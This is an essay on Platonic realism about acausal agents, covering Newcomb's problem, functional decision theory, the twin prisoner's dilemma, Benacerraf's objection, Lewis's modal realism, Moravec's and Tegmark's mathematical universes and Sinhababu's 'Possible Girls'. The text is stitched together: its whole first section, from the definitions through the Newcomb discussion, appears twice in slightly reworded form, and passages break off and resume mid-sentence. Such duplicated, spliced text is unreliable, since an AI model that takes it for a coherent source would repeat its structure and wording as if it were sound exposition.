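# Platonic realism about acausal agents and the claim that hypothetical minds are entering the physical world

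## What the idea claims, and the concepts it needs

Platonic realism about acausal agents is the view that minds which are only mathematically possible are real enough to bear on decisions people make in the physical world. Platonism holds that abstract objects such as numbers and programs exist independently of minds and outside space and time. An acausal agent is one with whom we have no causal contact, so its behaviour and ours can be connected only through reasoning. Some writers who take the view seriously add that such minds can come to affect the physical world, for instance through computers that run or predict them.

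Most of the discussion takes place on LessWrong, an internet forum about rationality and artificial intelligence, and among researchers close to the Machine Intelligence Research Institute in California. LessWrong's reference page *Acausal Trade*, last edited in 2022, lists some sixty posts, including a report on modelling cooperation in large worlds and an April Fools' Day announcement of an acausal trading platform. Academic philosophers developed much of the underlying material while working on older questions about numbers, possible worlds and rational choice. The idea's best-known wording comes from a 2023 forum comment by Vladimir Nesov, who wrote in reply to Andrew Critch's post *Acausal normalcy* that humanity is breaching the boundary of its realm into an "acausal primordial jungle". The comment is too short to define its terms or lay out premises, so anyone who wants to assess the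 view must piece the case together from work that other people wrote for other purposes.

### Three claims

The view combines three claims, each of which needs its own support. The existence claim is that mathematically possible minds exist, or are as real as physical ones. The relevance claim is that such minds give us reasons to act, whether or not they exist physically. The entry claim is that they can come to affect the physical world.

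A hypothetical mind can be relevant to a decision, at least in a modest sense, without existing. Suppose a chess player preparing alone for a match asks how a perfect player would answer a sacrifice she is considering. No perfect player has ever lived, and perhaps none ever will. She works out the reply, sees that it refutes the sacrifice, and decides not to play it. Her prediction about a merely possible mind has changed what she does, and it would have changed it just as much if she believed that numbers, programs and perfect players do not exist in any sense.

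Suppose she then writes a program that plays as the perfect player would and lets it choose the moves in a real game. Something that fits her description now affects the physical world, and again she need not believe that the player existed before she wrote the program. Her brother might instead believe that every possible player exists, as he thinks numbers do, but that this has no implications for Saturday's match, because for every possible player who would punish the sacrifice there is another who would fall for it.

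Few people would dispute the modest kind of relevance, but the writers on LessWrong argue for a stronger kind. In their cases, the possible mind also reasons about the person who is reasoning about it, and her choice makes a difference to what that mind does. Explaining how this could happen without any contact requires starting with something simpler than a mind.

### A sum and the machines that do it

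A computation is an abstract procedure whose definition fixes its results, whoever carries it out. A clerk with a pencil, a pocket calculator and an engineer on another planet will all get 7336 if they add 6288 and 1048 correctly. An instantiation is a physical process that carries out a computation, such as the movement of the pencil or the switching of the calculator's transistors. Instantiations happen at a place and a time, and they can go wrong. If a cosmic ray strikes the calculator and it displays 7335, the machine has failed to carry out the addition, but the correct answer is still 7336.

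*Functional Decision Theory* (Yudkowsky and Soares, 2017) uses calculators to distinguish two ways in which one event can depend on another. What a scribe in Paris copies from a calculator depends causally on the display, because light travels from it to her eye. Two calculators doing the same calculation on opposite sides of the globe send each other nothing, yet anyone who reads 7336 off the first can be fairly sure of what the second displays. Acausal dependence is a link of this second kind, which holds between two events because both reflect the same computation or reasoning, with no signal between them. It differs from coincidence. If a calculator in Paris and another in Tokyo both happen to be pink, the one in Tokyo would still have been pink had the one in Paris been green.

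Yudkowsky and Soares deny that the two calculators agree because human engineers built both, which would make the link causal. They argue that calculators built by humans and by aliens at opposite ends of the universe would agree as well. Eliezer Yudkowsky's *Ingredients of Timeless Decision Theory* (2009) gives a more exact argument, in which one calculator is sent to Mars and its twin to Venus, and an observer has completely examined the starting state of both. By the standard rules for reasoning about causes, once the causes of two effects are fully known, neither effect should give further information about the other. Yet an observer who has not done the sum herself still learns from the Mars calculator what the Venus one will display. Yudkowsky concludes that an unobserved common factor remains, namely her uncertainty about the result of the abstract computation.

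That argument works, but it gives no evidence that an object called "the sum" exists somewhere and makes the calculators agree. The common factor lies in what the observer does not know. Once she has added the numbers on paper, she can learn nothing more about the Venus calculator from the one on Mars. Acausal dependence is therefore a sound guide for someone who is still working a problem out, as anyone making a decision is.

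Extending the idea from sums to minds requires the further assumption that deciding is a computation, a procedure that takes in beliefs and goals and outputs an action. Many philosophers would dispute this. If it is true, then the question of what a given mind would decide in a given situation has a definite answer, as 6288 + 1048 does. That would hold even if nobody had built the mind, just as a sum has an answer even if nobody has added it.

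### Newcomb's problem

The physicist William Newcomb invented the puzzle that brought this kind of dependence into decision theory. Nozick (1969) published it in *Newcomb's Problem and Two Principles of Choice*, asking readers to imagine a being they were enormously confident could predict their choices. In Yudkowsky and Soares's version, the predictor has been right 99% of the time. Box A is transparent and holds $1,000. Box B is opaque. The predictor put $1,000,000 in box B if she predicted that the agent would take only that box, and left it empty if she predicted that the agent would take both. She has since left, and the agent may now take box B or both boxes.

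| | Box B is full | Box B is empty |
|---|---|---|
| Take box B alone | $1,000,000 | $0 |
| Take both boxes | $1,001,000 | $1,000 |

An agent who treats her own choice as evidence about the prediction will reckon as follows:

- Box B alone: 0.99 × $1,000,000 + 0.01 × $0 = $990,000
- Both boxes: 0.01 × $1,001,000 + 0.99 × $1,000 = $11,000

The predictor need not be nearly so accurate. If she is equally reliable about both kinds of people, the two sums are equal at an accuracy of 50.05%, so with these prizes any higher accuracy favours taking one box.

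Causal decision theorists, who judge an act by what it brings about, think the calculation uses the wrong probabilities. Let *q* be the probability that box B is full. The predictor has left, so nothing the agent does now can change *q*. Taking box B alone is worth *q* × $1,000,000. Taking both is worth $1,000 more, whatever *q* is.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Decision Theory* gives an example of how reasoning of the form "better whatever the facts are" can mislead. A student argues that studying is wasted effort whether he is going to pass the exam or fail it, so he may as well not study. His mistake is to treat passing as settled when studying would make it more likely. Causal decision theorists argue that the contents of box B, by contrast, are already settled, so taking only that box is evidence that it is full but does nothing to fill it. On their view, a sensible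 person chooses an act for the good it brings about rather than for the good it indicates.

People who take one box nevertheless tend to leave with a million dollars, and people who take both tend to leave with a thousand. The causal theorist's standard answer is that the puzzle rewards irrationality. She can agree that someone who expects to meet such a predictor should train herself beforehand to take one box, because the training influences the prediction, but she maintains that leaving the $1,000 behind is still a mistake once the boxes are in place. Yudkowsky and Soares deny that the puzzle is rigged, because Newcomb's predictor responds only to the act she foresees, however the agent arrives at it, and anyone can take one box. The puzzle would be rigged if the predictor paid only people who decide by a particular method, such as choosing whichever option comes first in the alphabet.

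I think this reply rebuts the charge of unfairness, but it doesn't settle the dispute. The causal theorist can accept that the game is fair and still insist that the money is either already there or not.

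## What the idea claims, and the concepts it needs

Platonic realism about acausal agents is the view that minds which are only mathematically possible are real enough to bear on decisions people make in the physical world. Platonism holds that abstract objects such as numbers and programs exist independently of minds and outside space and time. An acausal agent is one with whom we have no causal contact, so only reasoning can link its behaviour to ours. Some writers who take the view seriously add that such minds can come to affect the physical world, for instance through computers that run or predict them.

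Most of the discussion takes place on LessWrong, an internet forum about rationality and artificial intelligence, and among researchers close to the Machine Intelligence Research Institute in California. LessWrong's reference page *Acausal Trade*, last edited in 2022, lists about sixty posts. Much of what the idea draws on comes from academic philosophers' work on older questions about numbers, possible worlds and rational choice. The idea's best-known wording comes from a 2023 forum comment by Vladimir Nesov, who wrote in reply to Andrew Critch's post *Acausal normalcy* that humanity is breaching the boundary of its realm into an "acausal primordial jungle". The comment is too short to define its terms or set out its premises, so anyone assessing the view must assemble the argument from work that other people wrote for other purposes.

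### Three claims

The view combines three claims, and each needs its own support. The existence claim is that mathematically possible minds exist, or are as real as physical ones. The relevance claim is that such minds give us reasons to act, whether or not they exist physically. The entry claim is that they can come to affect the physical world.

A mind can be relevant to a decision, at least in a modest sense, without existing. Suppose a chess player preparing alone for a match is considering a sacrifice and asks how a perfect player would answer it. No perfect player has ever lived, and perhaps none ever will. She works out the reply, sees that it refutes the sacrifice, and drops the line. Her prediction about a merely possible mind has changed what she does, and it would have changed it just as much if she believed that numbers, programs and perfect players do not exist in any sense.

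Suppose she then writes a program that plays as the perfect player would and lets it choose the moves in a real game. Something that fits her description now affects the physical world, and again she doesn't have to believe that the player existed before she wrote the program. Her brother might instead believe that every possible player exists, as he thinks numbers do, but conclude that their existence has no bearing on Saturday's match, because for every possible player who would punish the sacrifice there is another who would fall for it.

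Hardly anyone would dispute the modest kind of relevance, but the writers on LessWrong claim a stronger kind. In their cases, the possible mind also reasons about the person reasoning about it, and her choice makes a difference to what that mind does. An example simpler than a mind helps show how this could happen without any contact.

### A sum and the machines that do it

A computation is an abstract procedure whose definition fixes its results, whoever or whatever carries it out. A clerk with a pencil, a pocket calculator and an engineer on another planet will all get 7336 if they add 6288 and 1048 correctly. An instantiation of a computation is a physical process that carries it out, such as the movement of the clerk's pencil or the switching of the calculator's transistors. Instantiations happen at a place and a time, and they can go wrong. If a cosmic ray strikes the calculator and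 makes it display 7335, the calculator has failed to carry out the addition, but the correct result is still 7336.

*Functional Decision Theory* (Yudkowsky and Soares, 2017) uses calculators to distinguish two ways in which one event can depend on another. A scribe in Paris who writes down whatever a calculator displays depends on it causally, since light travels from the display to her eye. Two calculators doing the same calculation on opposite sides of the globe send each other nothing, yet anyone who reads 7336 on the first can be fairly sure of what the second displays. This is acausal dependence, a link between two events that holds because both reflect the same computation or reasoning, with no signal between them. If calculators in Paris and Tokyo both happen to be pink, their matching colors are only a coincidence, because the Tokyo calculator would still be pink if the Paris one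 were green.

Yudkowsky and Soares argue that calculators built by humans and by aliens at opposite ends of the universe would also agree, so the agreement does not depend on a causal link through shared human engineering. Eliezer Yudkowsky's *Ingredients of Timeless Decision Theory* (2009) gives a more exact argument. Suppose one calculator is sent to Mars and its twin to Venus, and an observer has completely examined the starting state of both. By the standard rules for reasoning about causes, someone who fully knows the causes of two effects should learn nothing more about one effect from the other. But an observer who has not done the sum herself still learns from the Mars calculator what the Venus one will display. Yudkowsky concludes that an unobserved common factor remains, namely her uncertainty about the result of the abstract computation.

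The argument works, but it gives no evidence that an object called "the sum" exists somewhere and makes the calculators agree. The common factor is the observer's uncertainty about the sum. Once she has added the numbers on paper, she learns nothing more about the Venus calculator from the one on Mars. Acausal dependence is therefore a sound guide for someone who is still working out a problem, as anyone making a decision is.

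Extending the claim from sums to minds also requires assuming that deciding is a computation, a procedure that takes in beliefs and goals and outputs an action. Many philosophers would dispute this. If it is true, there is a definite answer to what a given mind would decide in a given situation, just as there is to 6288 + 1048, even if nobody has ever built the mind or done the sum.

### Newcomb's problem

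The physicist William Newcomb devised the puzzle that brought this kind of dependence into decision theory. Nozick (1969) published it in *Newcomb's Problem and Two Principles of Choice*, which asked readers to imagine that they had enormous confidence in a predictor's power to predict their choices. In Yudkowsky and Soares's version, 99% of the predictor's past predictions were correct. Box A is transparent and holds $1,000. Box B is opaque. The predictor put $1,000,000 in box B if she predicted that the agent would take only that box, and left it empty if she predicted that the agent would take both. She has since gone away, and the agent may now take either box B alone or both boxes.

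| | Box B is full | Box B is empty |
|---|---|---|
| Take box B alone | $1,000,000 | $0 |
| Take both boxes | $1,001,000 | $1,000 |

An agent who treats her own choice as evidence about the prediction will reckon as follows:

- Box B alone: 0.99 × $1,000,000 + 0.01 × $0 = $990,000
- Both boxes: 0.01 × $1,001,000 + 0.99 × $1,000 = $11,000

The predictor need not be nearly so accurate. If she is equally reliable about people who take one box and people who take both, the two expected payoffs with these prizes are equal at an accuracy of 50.05%, and any higher accuracy favours taking one box.

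Causal decision theorists, who judge an act by what it brings about, think the calculation uses the wrong probabilities. Let *q* be the probability that box B is full. The predictor has left, so nothing the agent does now can change *q*. Taking box B alone is worth *q* × $1,000,000, and taking both boxes is worth $1,000 more, whatever *q* is.

Reasoning of the form "better whatever the facts are" can mislead. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Decision Theory* gives the example of a student who argues that studying is wasted effort whether he is going to pass the exam or fail it, so he may as well not study. He ignores that studying would make him more likely to pass. The causal theorist points out that in Newcomb's problem the agent has no such influence over the contents of box B. Taking one box is a sign that box B is full but does nothing to fill it, and on the causal theorist's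 view a sensible person aims at good results rather than signs of them.

People who take one box nevertheless tend to leave with a million dollars, while people who take both tend to leave with a thousand. Causal theorists usually answer that the puzzle rewards irrationality. They can agree that someone who expects to meet such a predictor should train herself beforehand to take one box, because the training influences the prediction. But they maintain that once the boxes are in place, leaving the $1,000 behind is still a mistake. Yudkowsky and Soares deny that the puzzle is unfair. A predictor who paid only people who follow the rule "choose whichever option comes first in the alphabet" would be rewarding a way of deciding, whereas Newcomb's predictor responds only to the act she foresees, however the agent arrives at it, and anyone can take one box.

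That reply answers the charge of unfairness but does not settle the main dispute, because a causal theorist can grant that the game is fair and still insist that the money is either there or not. The two sides disagree about what to hold fixed when the agent imagines choosing otherwise. The causal theorist holds the prediction fixed and varies the act. Yudkowsky and Soares vary both together, because they argue that a reliable predictor must have an accurate model of the agent, which makes the model and the agent like the two calculators. In a 2020 survey of philosophers, 39.0% chose both boxes and 31.2% chose one.

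### The prisoner's dilemma against a copy

The same trouble arises without a predictor in the prisoner's dilemma against an exact copy. An agent and her psychological twin must each cooperate or defect. They cannot communicate, and each knows that the other reasons exactly as she does. In Yudkowsky and Soares's version, each gets $1,000,000 if both cooperate and $1,000 if both defect. If only one defects, she gets $1,001,000 and the other gets nothing.

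A causal theorist defects, because defecting adds $1,000 whatever the twin does. The twin reasons the same way, and both leave with $1,000. An agent who gives weight to acausal dependence, and who considers only her own money, argues that the same reasoning is running in both rooms. If it leads her to cooperate, it leads her twin to cooperate too, and she gets $1 million.

The amounts match those in Newcomb's problem, and David Lewis (1979) explained why in *Prisoners' Dilemma Is a Newcomb Problem*. In his version, a prisoner who rats on his partner takes a transparent box containing a thousand dollars. A prisoner who doesn't rat gets no reward for it, but his partner receives a million in an opaque box. Each prisoner therefore faces a visible thousand and an opaque box whose contents depend on what someone very like him has decided. Lewis considered ratting rational, and said he chose the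 name for that reason. The similarity between the problems doesn't settle whether to take one box or both, but it makes it harder to defend taking both boxes while cooperating with the twin, or taking one box while ratting.

In both puzzles, however, the other party, whether predictor or twin, exists. Acausal trade is mutual benefit between agents who cannot communicate, each acting on its reasoning about what the other would do. According to *Acausal Trade*, the traders need not be alike, share any goals or have direct evidence that the other exists. Each estimates how likely it is that a suitable partner exists and weights its efforts accordingly. Someone can therefore take one box, cooperate with her twin, and still reject the relevance claim for minds that exist nowhere, because in their case there is no other party to predict or choose anything.

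### Whether computations exist

The two puzzles don't require computations to exist as objects. Whether they do is one case of an old question about numbers. "3 is prime" seems to describe the number 3 in the same way that "The moon is round" describes the moon. Platonists think it does, and that the number 3 is an abstract object. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Platonism in Metaphysics* defines an abstract object as something that is outside space and time, is not physical, is neither a mind nor an idea in one, and causes nothing. Nominalism, as usually defined today, is the view that there are no abstract objects (Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, *Platonism in the Philosophy of Mathematics*). Fictionalism is a kind of nominalism which holds that "3 is prime" does purport to describe an abstract object and is therefore, strictly speaking, untrue, like the sentences of *Alice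 in Wonderland*.

The main argument for platonism starts from the truth of ordinary mathematics. "3 is prime" is true and is about 3, so 3 exists. It cannot be a physical thing or an idea in somebody's head, because the truths of arithmetic do not depend on how many things or ideas the universe contains. A parallel argument for possible minds would be that a perfect chess player exists because it is true that the perfect player would answer a sacrifice in a certain way. Some nominalists avoid the conclusion about numbers by rewriting the sentence as "if there were numbers, 3 would be prime". The usual objection is that people who call 3 prime do not mean a conditional. That objection does not apply to possible minds, because a chess player who describes the perfect player's reply does mean that if there were a perfect player, it would reply this way. The argument is therefore weaker for minds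 than for numbers.

Yudkowsky and Soares leave the question of platonism open. They describe decision-makers as sharing a logical object, but only to simplify the exposition, and they compare the alternatives an agent imagines to notes on scratch paper. A decision theory can therefore use acausal dependence without assuming platonism.

Platonism would not fully support the entry claim. If no abstract object is a mind, then at most a program exists in the platonist's sense, and it is a separate question whether a program that nobody runs thinks or wants anything. An object that causes nothing also cannot bring itself into the physical world. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that some philosophers drop causal inertness from the definition of an abstract object, and a defender of literal entry would have to do the same. Otherwise entry can only mean that people build a machine that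 instantiates the program, and the people and the machine are the causes. Causal inertness also makes it hard to explain how anyone could know anything about abstract objects, which is the objection that opponents of platonism press hardest.

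## Possible people and mathematical universes, 1973 to 2008

### Knowing about objects that cause nothing

Paul Benacerraf's 1973 article *Mathematical Truth* gave the objection from causal inertness its standard form. Benacerraf wanted a philosophy of mathematics to take statements about numbers at face value, as platonists do, and also to fit a believable account of how people know things, which for him meant a causal account. On such an account, a traveller knows about Lyon because light from its buildings has reached her eyes, or because she owns a map by someone who went there. Numbers as platonists describe them cause nothing, so a causal account can't explain how anyone knows about them.

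Many philosophers have since stopped believing that all knowledge needs a causal link, and Hartry Field restated the problem in the 1980s without that assumption. If platonism is true, mathematicians' beliefs agree remarkably well with the facts about numbers, and that agreement needs an explanation. When a forecaster gets the weather right nine days in ten, we assume that something connects her forecasts with the weather. A platonist who thinks that numbers cause nothing and are affected by nothing has few ways to explain the agreement. Anyone who claims to know what a merely possible agent wants faces the same difficulty.

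Mark Balaguer offered what is probably the best platonist reply in *Platonism and Anti-Platonism in Mathematics* (1998). On the view he describes, plenitudinous platonism, every mathematical object that could exist does exist, so every consistent mathematical theory describes something. Similarly, if an ocean contained an island of every possible shape, a cartographer could invent islands at her desk and her maps would all be accurate, provided the shapes were possible. She could check that without leaving her desk, because testing a description for contradictions requires no contact with the thing described.

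Mathematicians still need some reason to think that all possible mathematical objects exist. Balaguer answers that he only has to show how people could have mathematical knowledge if platonism were true. He doesn't claim that it is true, and by the end of the book he holds that there is no fact of the matter about whether his platonism or fictionalism is correct.

If plenitude extends to minds, a person who imagines a mind in consistent detail has described one that exists. Her description also fits many other minds, which differ in details she left out, and she has no way to specify which one she meant. None of these minds influenced what she imagined, since she would have imagined the same thing if none of them existed.

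### Worlds as real as this one

In *On the Plurality of Worlds* (1986), published twelve years before Balaguer's book, David Lewis defended a plenitude that includes people. He wanted to explain what makes claims about possibility true. Saul Kripke's logic connects "I could have become a dentist" with a possible world where the speaker is a dentist, but as the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Modal Metaphysics* points out, the logic does not specify what a possible world is. Lewis answered that it is a universe as concrete as ours. *Lewis's On the Plurality of Worlds* (Bricker 2014) sets out the resulting doctrine, modal realism, which holds that whatever might have happened here does happen in some other world. Some worlds contain talking donkeys made of flesh and blood. Whatever you might have done, you have a counterpart who does it, and who is just like you until shortly before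 your lives diverge.

Lewis explained how all these worlds could be equally real even though we call only ours actual. He thought "actual" works like "here". A woman in Lima and a woman in Oslo can both truly say "I am here", though neither city has a special property of being "here". In the same way, the inhabitants of every world are right to call their own world actual.

Lewis argued that we should believe in these worlds because they are useful. They let him give tidy accounts of possibility, causation, properties and much else, and he compared accepting them to the way mathematicians accept sets for their usefulness. He admitted that philosophers can get most of these benefits by treating possible worlds as something more modest, such as consistent stories about how things might have gone. On that view there is a story about a talking donkey but no talking donkey. Hardly any philosopher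 has accepted Lewis's full position.

He also had an answer to Benacerraf. He thought we need causal contact to learn about things that could have been otherwise, such as whether it rained in Lyon last night, but not to learn that some world contains a talking donkey. That could not have been otherwise, so an instrument would have nothing to detect. This explains why nobody should demand a causal test, but it does less to explain why our opinions about possibility should be right.

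In Lewis's theory, possible worlds are isolated from one another, so nothing can travel between them. He held that two things belong to the same world when some distance in space or time separates them. He also thought that one event causes another when the second would not have happened without the first, and he could make no sense of such dependence between worlds. If a machine appeared to fetch a visitor from another possible world, he would have concluded that the visitor came from a remote part of ours. Modal realism therefore supports a very strong form of the existence claim but rules out literal entry by definition.

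In *From Cross-World Predication to Cross-World Travel*, a master's thesis in logic at the University of Amsterdam, Hoogstra (2020) proposes to amend Lewis's theory so that worlds can interact. He argues that any formal language in which one can compare worlds, as in "I could have been wealthier than I actually am", is also one in which one can describe interaction and travel between them. Even if he is right, being able to state a claim is no reason to believe it. Hoogstra also treats insurance policies as a form of cross-world interaction. A homeowner buys cover because her house might burn down, and if Lewis is right, a house just like hers does burn down in another world. But she bases her decision on her own estimate of the risk, which she formed from fires in her own town, and she would decide the same way if there were no other worlds.

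### Whether it matters what anyone does

In *Theories of Actuality* (1974), Robert Adams raised an objection to the theory Lewis had already sketched. Suppose a woman comes to a pond where a child is drowning. On this theory, there are worlds where a woman just like her wades in and worlds where she walks on, and all of them exist whatever she does. Wading in would therefore not reduce the number of drowned children in reality as a whole. Adams asked what could be wrong with bringing about an evil that will happen in another world anyway. Mark Heller returned to the objection in a 2003 paper whose title ends "How I learned to stop worrying and let the children drown".

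The objection requires only that reality contain exactly the same worlds whichever way she acts. It doesn't depend on adding up good and evil, and it is far from clear that such a sum would mean anything when infinitely many worlds contain infinitely many rescued children and infinitely many drowned ones.

Lewis replied that a decent person wants this child to live and wants not to cause a death, rather than aiming to improve reality as a whole. She cannot affect what happens to strangers in other worlds. He granted that modal realism would undermine an ethics that requires each of us to maximise good impartially across all worlds, but he regarded such an ethics as a philosopher's invention, no closer to common sense than his own theory.

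Lewis's reply to Adams works for most people, but less well for a utilitarian, who counts everyone's happiness equally and may see no reason why the boundary of a world should matter more than the boundary of a country. It also creates a problem for anyone who hopes to base the relevance claim on modal realism. Lewis explains why we should still care how we act by limiting our concern to people we can affect causally. That limit gives no weight to the inhabitants of other worlds, so anyone who wants to count them must find another answer to Adams.

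### Moravec's library

In *Simulation, Consciousness, Existence* (1998), first published in the magazine *Telepolis* in 1996, the roboticist Hans Moravec came to a similar plenitude by thinking about computers. He restated the argument in *Existence as Ascription* (1999), where he began by assuming that properly designed minds in computers can have conscious experiences just as minds in flesh can, and that experiences of a rich virtual world can be as vivid as those of the physical one.

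Moravec considered a person who lives inside a simulation that nobody is watching. The machine could run slowly, or in bursts, or store its numbers as Roman numerals, and for her life would go on as before. An outsider who wants to see her needs a method for translating the machine's states into pictures. Moravec found no principled limit on how complicated that method could be, so he allowed any method, including an enormous table that lists a picture for every state. With a suitable table, the ticking of a clock or the jostling of atoms in a rock translates into the history of any world. Moravec accepted this. He reasoned that if the machine can shrink to nothing and leave her life intact, her life never depended on the machine. In his view, she exists as a pattern of abstract relations, computers, books and brains are ways of looking at such patterns, and our own world is the abstract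 world that happens to contain us.

The argument is weakest where it relies on a table that pairs a clock's ticks with the events of a woman's life. The clock only keeps time, and whoever compiles the table supplies the events. Philosophers still dispute which computations a physical system carries out, but few would say that the clock computes the woman's life. Without that step, the argument shows at most that a mind could run on many kinds of machine, and it leaves open whether a mind could exist without one.

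Moravec himself gave the best reason to think that abstract existence makes little practical difference. He imagines a library of every possible book, arranged alphabetically. It contains every masterpiece but holds almost no information as a whole, because one short phrase describes the entire collection. To reach a particular book, the reader chooses the stack for its first letter, then the branch for its second, and so on. With an alphabet of 32 characters, each choice takes five bits, so finding a book of 500,000 characters takes 2.5 million bits, the same number needed to type it out. A researcher looking for a hypothetical mind among all possible minds faces the same problem, because specifying the mind precisely enough to find it amounts to writing it.

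Moravec went further on ethics than Lewis's critics had. If every suffering mind already exists in the abstract, then a programmer who simulates someone in agony creates no suffering and only observes it, as a novelist does with an unhappy character. Moravec thought such simulations could still be wrong because of their consequences in our own future. They might corrupt the people who watch them, and tortured minds might "leak out to haunt the world in data networks or physical bodies". This is an early version of the entry claim, and the route it describes is an ordinary causal one. Moravec noted that an outsider can interact with a simulated world only through a two-way information channel. A mind that escaped through a network would need a computer running it and a physical connection to that network. He expected the minds in rocks, by contrast, to stay out of reach, perhaps forever, because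 nobody has the table needed to decode them.

### From an external reality to pure structure

The physicist Max Tegmark (2007), in *The Mathematical Universe*, needs no premise about consciousness to reach abstract worlds. His argument has four steps.

1. There is a physical reality completely independent of human beings. Tegmark calls this the external reality hypothesis.
2. A complete description of that reality must make sense to aliens or future supercomputers that share none of our concepts. It therefore cannot rely on words like "particle" or "observation", which Tegmark calls baggage.
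3. Once the baggage has gone, all that remains is a set of entities with relations between them, and the names of the entities are arbitrary labels. That is what a mathematical structure is.
4. Two structures that match one to one, relation for relation, are the same structure. So if physical reality matches a mathematical structure in this way, it is that structure.

Tegmark illustrates the third step with a structure that has only two elements and one operation. The elements can be called 0 and 1, with 1 + 1 = 0, or "even" and "odd", with odd and odd making even. Both labelings describe the same structure, and Tegmark's coding scheme gives it the string 11220000110. His example at the other extreme is the Norse myth of a giant tree whose trunk supports the Earth. The myth consists entirely of baggage because it leaves "tree" and "Earth" undefined.

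The conclusion is the mathematical universe hypothesis, that our physical world is a mathematical structure. This alone does not imply that other universes exist. If we also assume that all mathematical structures exist, then ours is one of a vast number of equally real universes.

*Our Mathematical Universe?* (2014) accepts much of this, including the external reality, the objective description of it and the existence of all pure structures, but disputes the fourth step. The premises show only that the physical world instantiates a mathematical structure, which is a weaker claim than that it is one. A game of chess and the written record of its moves match relation for relation, but only the game involves pieces of wood. Tegmark replies that any further property of the world that no structure captures would have no observable effects, so science should not concern itself with it. That is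 a fair complaint about idle hypotheses, but it does not show that the property is absent, and a critic may think that the difference between a universe and a description of one is such a property. *Some comments on "The Mathematical Universe"* (2009) argues that Tegmark needs a radical reductionism here, on which every element of reality reduces to mathematical entities.

Tegmark argues, as evidence for his hypothesis, that it would explain why mathematics works so well in physics and that it predicts physicists will keep finding mathematical regularities in nature. But someone who believes that mathematics merely describes the world very well would expect the same discoveries, so those discoveries do little to support one view over the other. *The Beginning and the End* (2013) raises the suspicion that Tegmark has replaced a god of the gaps with a mathematics of the gaps.

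If he is right, no mathematical structure can enter another, because each is unchanging and outside space and time. Tegmark compares a universe's history to a film and the structure to the whole videotape. An observer is a complicated pattern within the tape, and she experiences time passing although the tape itself never changes. As with abstract programs, a mind's entry into our universe could mean only that our universe contains a machine carrying out the same computation as a mind in another structure. That other mind would be neither better nor worse off for it.

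### The measure problem

A physicist who believes in all these universes has trouble predicting anything. When she drops a cup, observers with all her memories up to that moment exist both in universes where the cup falls and in universes where it hangs in the air. To keep expecting the cup to fall, she must give more weight to the universes where it does. This weighting is called a measure, and the problem of choosing one is called the measure problem.

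Equal weights don't work. If each of infinitely many structures gets the same weight above zero, the total is infinite, and if each structure on an endless list gets zero, the total is zero. Unequal weights can add up to one if the first structure on the list gets a half, the second a quarter, the third an eighth, and so on. But this method requires listing the structures, and there are too many mathematical structures to fit on even an endless list.

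Tegmark tries to avoid this problem by supposing that only computable and decidable structures exist, roughly those whose relations a computer can work out in a finite number of steps. A finite string of digits specifies each structure, so they can all be listed. He suggests that this restriction eases the measure problem and may help explain why our physical laws look so simple.

The list makes a measure possible but does not determine which measure is right. Reordering the list can reduce a universe's share of the total weight from half to a billionth. A natural choice is to put short specifications first, and Moravec (1999) had proposed something similar in *Alternate deductive route to the existence of all universes*. All universes together, like the library, need no information to specify, but he thought we should most likely find ourselves in those that individually need the least.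 That would fit the orderly world we see, but it is a further assumption that does not follow from the existence of the universes. Some later writers would treat such weights as measures of how much one cares about each universe, in which case there may be no correct measure.

Restricting existence to computable structures creates two problems. Tegmark illustrates the idea that the world is a structure with Newtonian gravity, general relativity and quantum field theory. All three use the continuum of real numbers, and it is not obvious how to rebuild them out of computable parts. The restriction also weakens Balaguer's reply to Benacerraf. Balaguer could explain mathematical knowledge without any contact with mathematical objects because, in his view, every consistent theory describes some structure that exists. If only computable structures exist, mathematicians also need to know which structures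 those are, and they cannot learn this just by checking that a theory is consistent.

### A love affair between worlds

Neil Sinhababu's "Possible Girls", published in the *Pacific Philosophical Quarterly* in 2008, is about having a relationship with a merely possible person. He told Linch, in an interview in *On Humean Nature*, that the idea came to him when he was single, lonely and reading Lewis. He realised that if Lewis was right, there must be lonely women in other worlds who had crushes on him and also believed Lewis. According to the abstract, reproduced in *Paper of the Day*, the paper gives a way to single out a possible person who loves the reader rather than one of the reader's counterparts. The paper is a joke, but it is also a serious test of whether two parties who have never met can have one another in mind, as many proposals for acausal trade require.

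For example, a woman named Ana might live in our world and her lover, Ben, in another. Ana writes that she wants a kind man who plays the cello, believes in modal realism, has written a description that fits her, and loves the woman it describes. Nothing in Ana's description is contradictory, so if Lewis is right, some world contains such a man, and Ana has a lover who returns her affection.

Uniqueness is harder to establish. Ana's description omits details such as Ben's shoe size and the number of trees in his street, and there is a different man for every way of filling them in. If she leaves just forty independent yes-or-no details open, more than a trillion different kinds of men fit her description, so she has fallen in love with many men rather than one.

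Ben has the same problem in reverse. Any incomplete description of Ana also fits her counterparts, including one who is exactly like her until tomorrow and then starts seeing someone else. Sinhababu deals with this by imagining a girlfriend who knows every part of his life "down to a microphysical description", in a passage that a commenter quotes in *Impossible lovers and trans-world love letters* (2018). A complete description of Ana's world would separate her from counterparts in worlds that differ from it, but not from counterparts in exact duplicates of it, if there are any. Lewis took no position on whether there are. A single world can also contain several candidates. *Propositions and counterpart theory* gives the example of Hubert Humphrey, the American politician, whose zygote might have split and developed into twins. On Lewis's theory, both twins would count as his counterparts.

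Ana can't single out Ben either, because a complete description of his world wouldn't fit in her head, and the details she makes up describe many people at once. She might do better by choosing a world with simple laws and a simple beginning, so that a few lines fix everything that ever happens in it. But then she can no longer stipulate what Ben is like. She has to work out what the laws produce, and they may well produce no cellist, or one who has never thought of her.

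Ana writes love letters to Ben and then composes his replies, on the grounds that some man fitting her description did write exactly those words. In *Acausal romance*, a discussion of the paper on LessWrong, one commenter objects that each letter adds a condition to the description and so changes who the beloved is, which is hardly monogamous. Another suggests that the description covered all the letters from the start, past and future. On that view Ana stays faithful, but she will not know to whom until she has written the last letter.

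Reciprocity fails for a deeper reason, which is that Ben's love agrees with Ana's because she searched all possible men for one whose love agreed with hers. Two calculators working on the same sum, by contrast, agree because they carry out the same computation. Ana could have found a man who despised her just as easily. If she decides tomorrow to stop writing, no man anywhere changes his mind. Her decision changes only which men fit her description of the man she wants, since those who expected her to stop were thinking of her, while those who expected her to continue loved a counterpart.

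A measure would help settle how much each of these men should count, but one commenter in *Acausal romance* thinks that a meaningful measure would undermine the whole idea. The objection has some merit, since a man whom Ana describes in great detail might well receive a tiny weight. Without a measure, though, she has no reason to attend to her admirers rather than to the equally real men who despise her.

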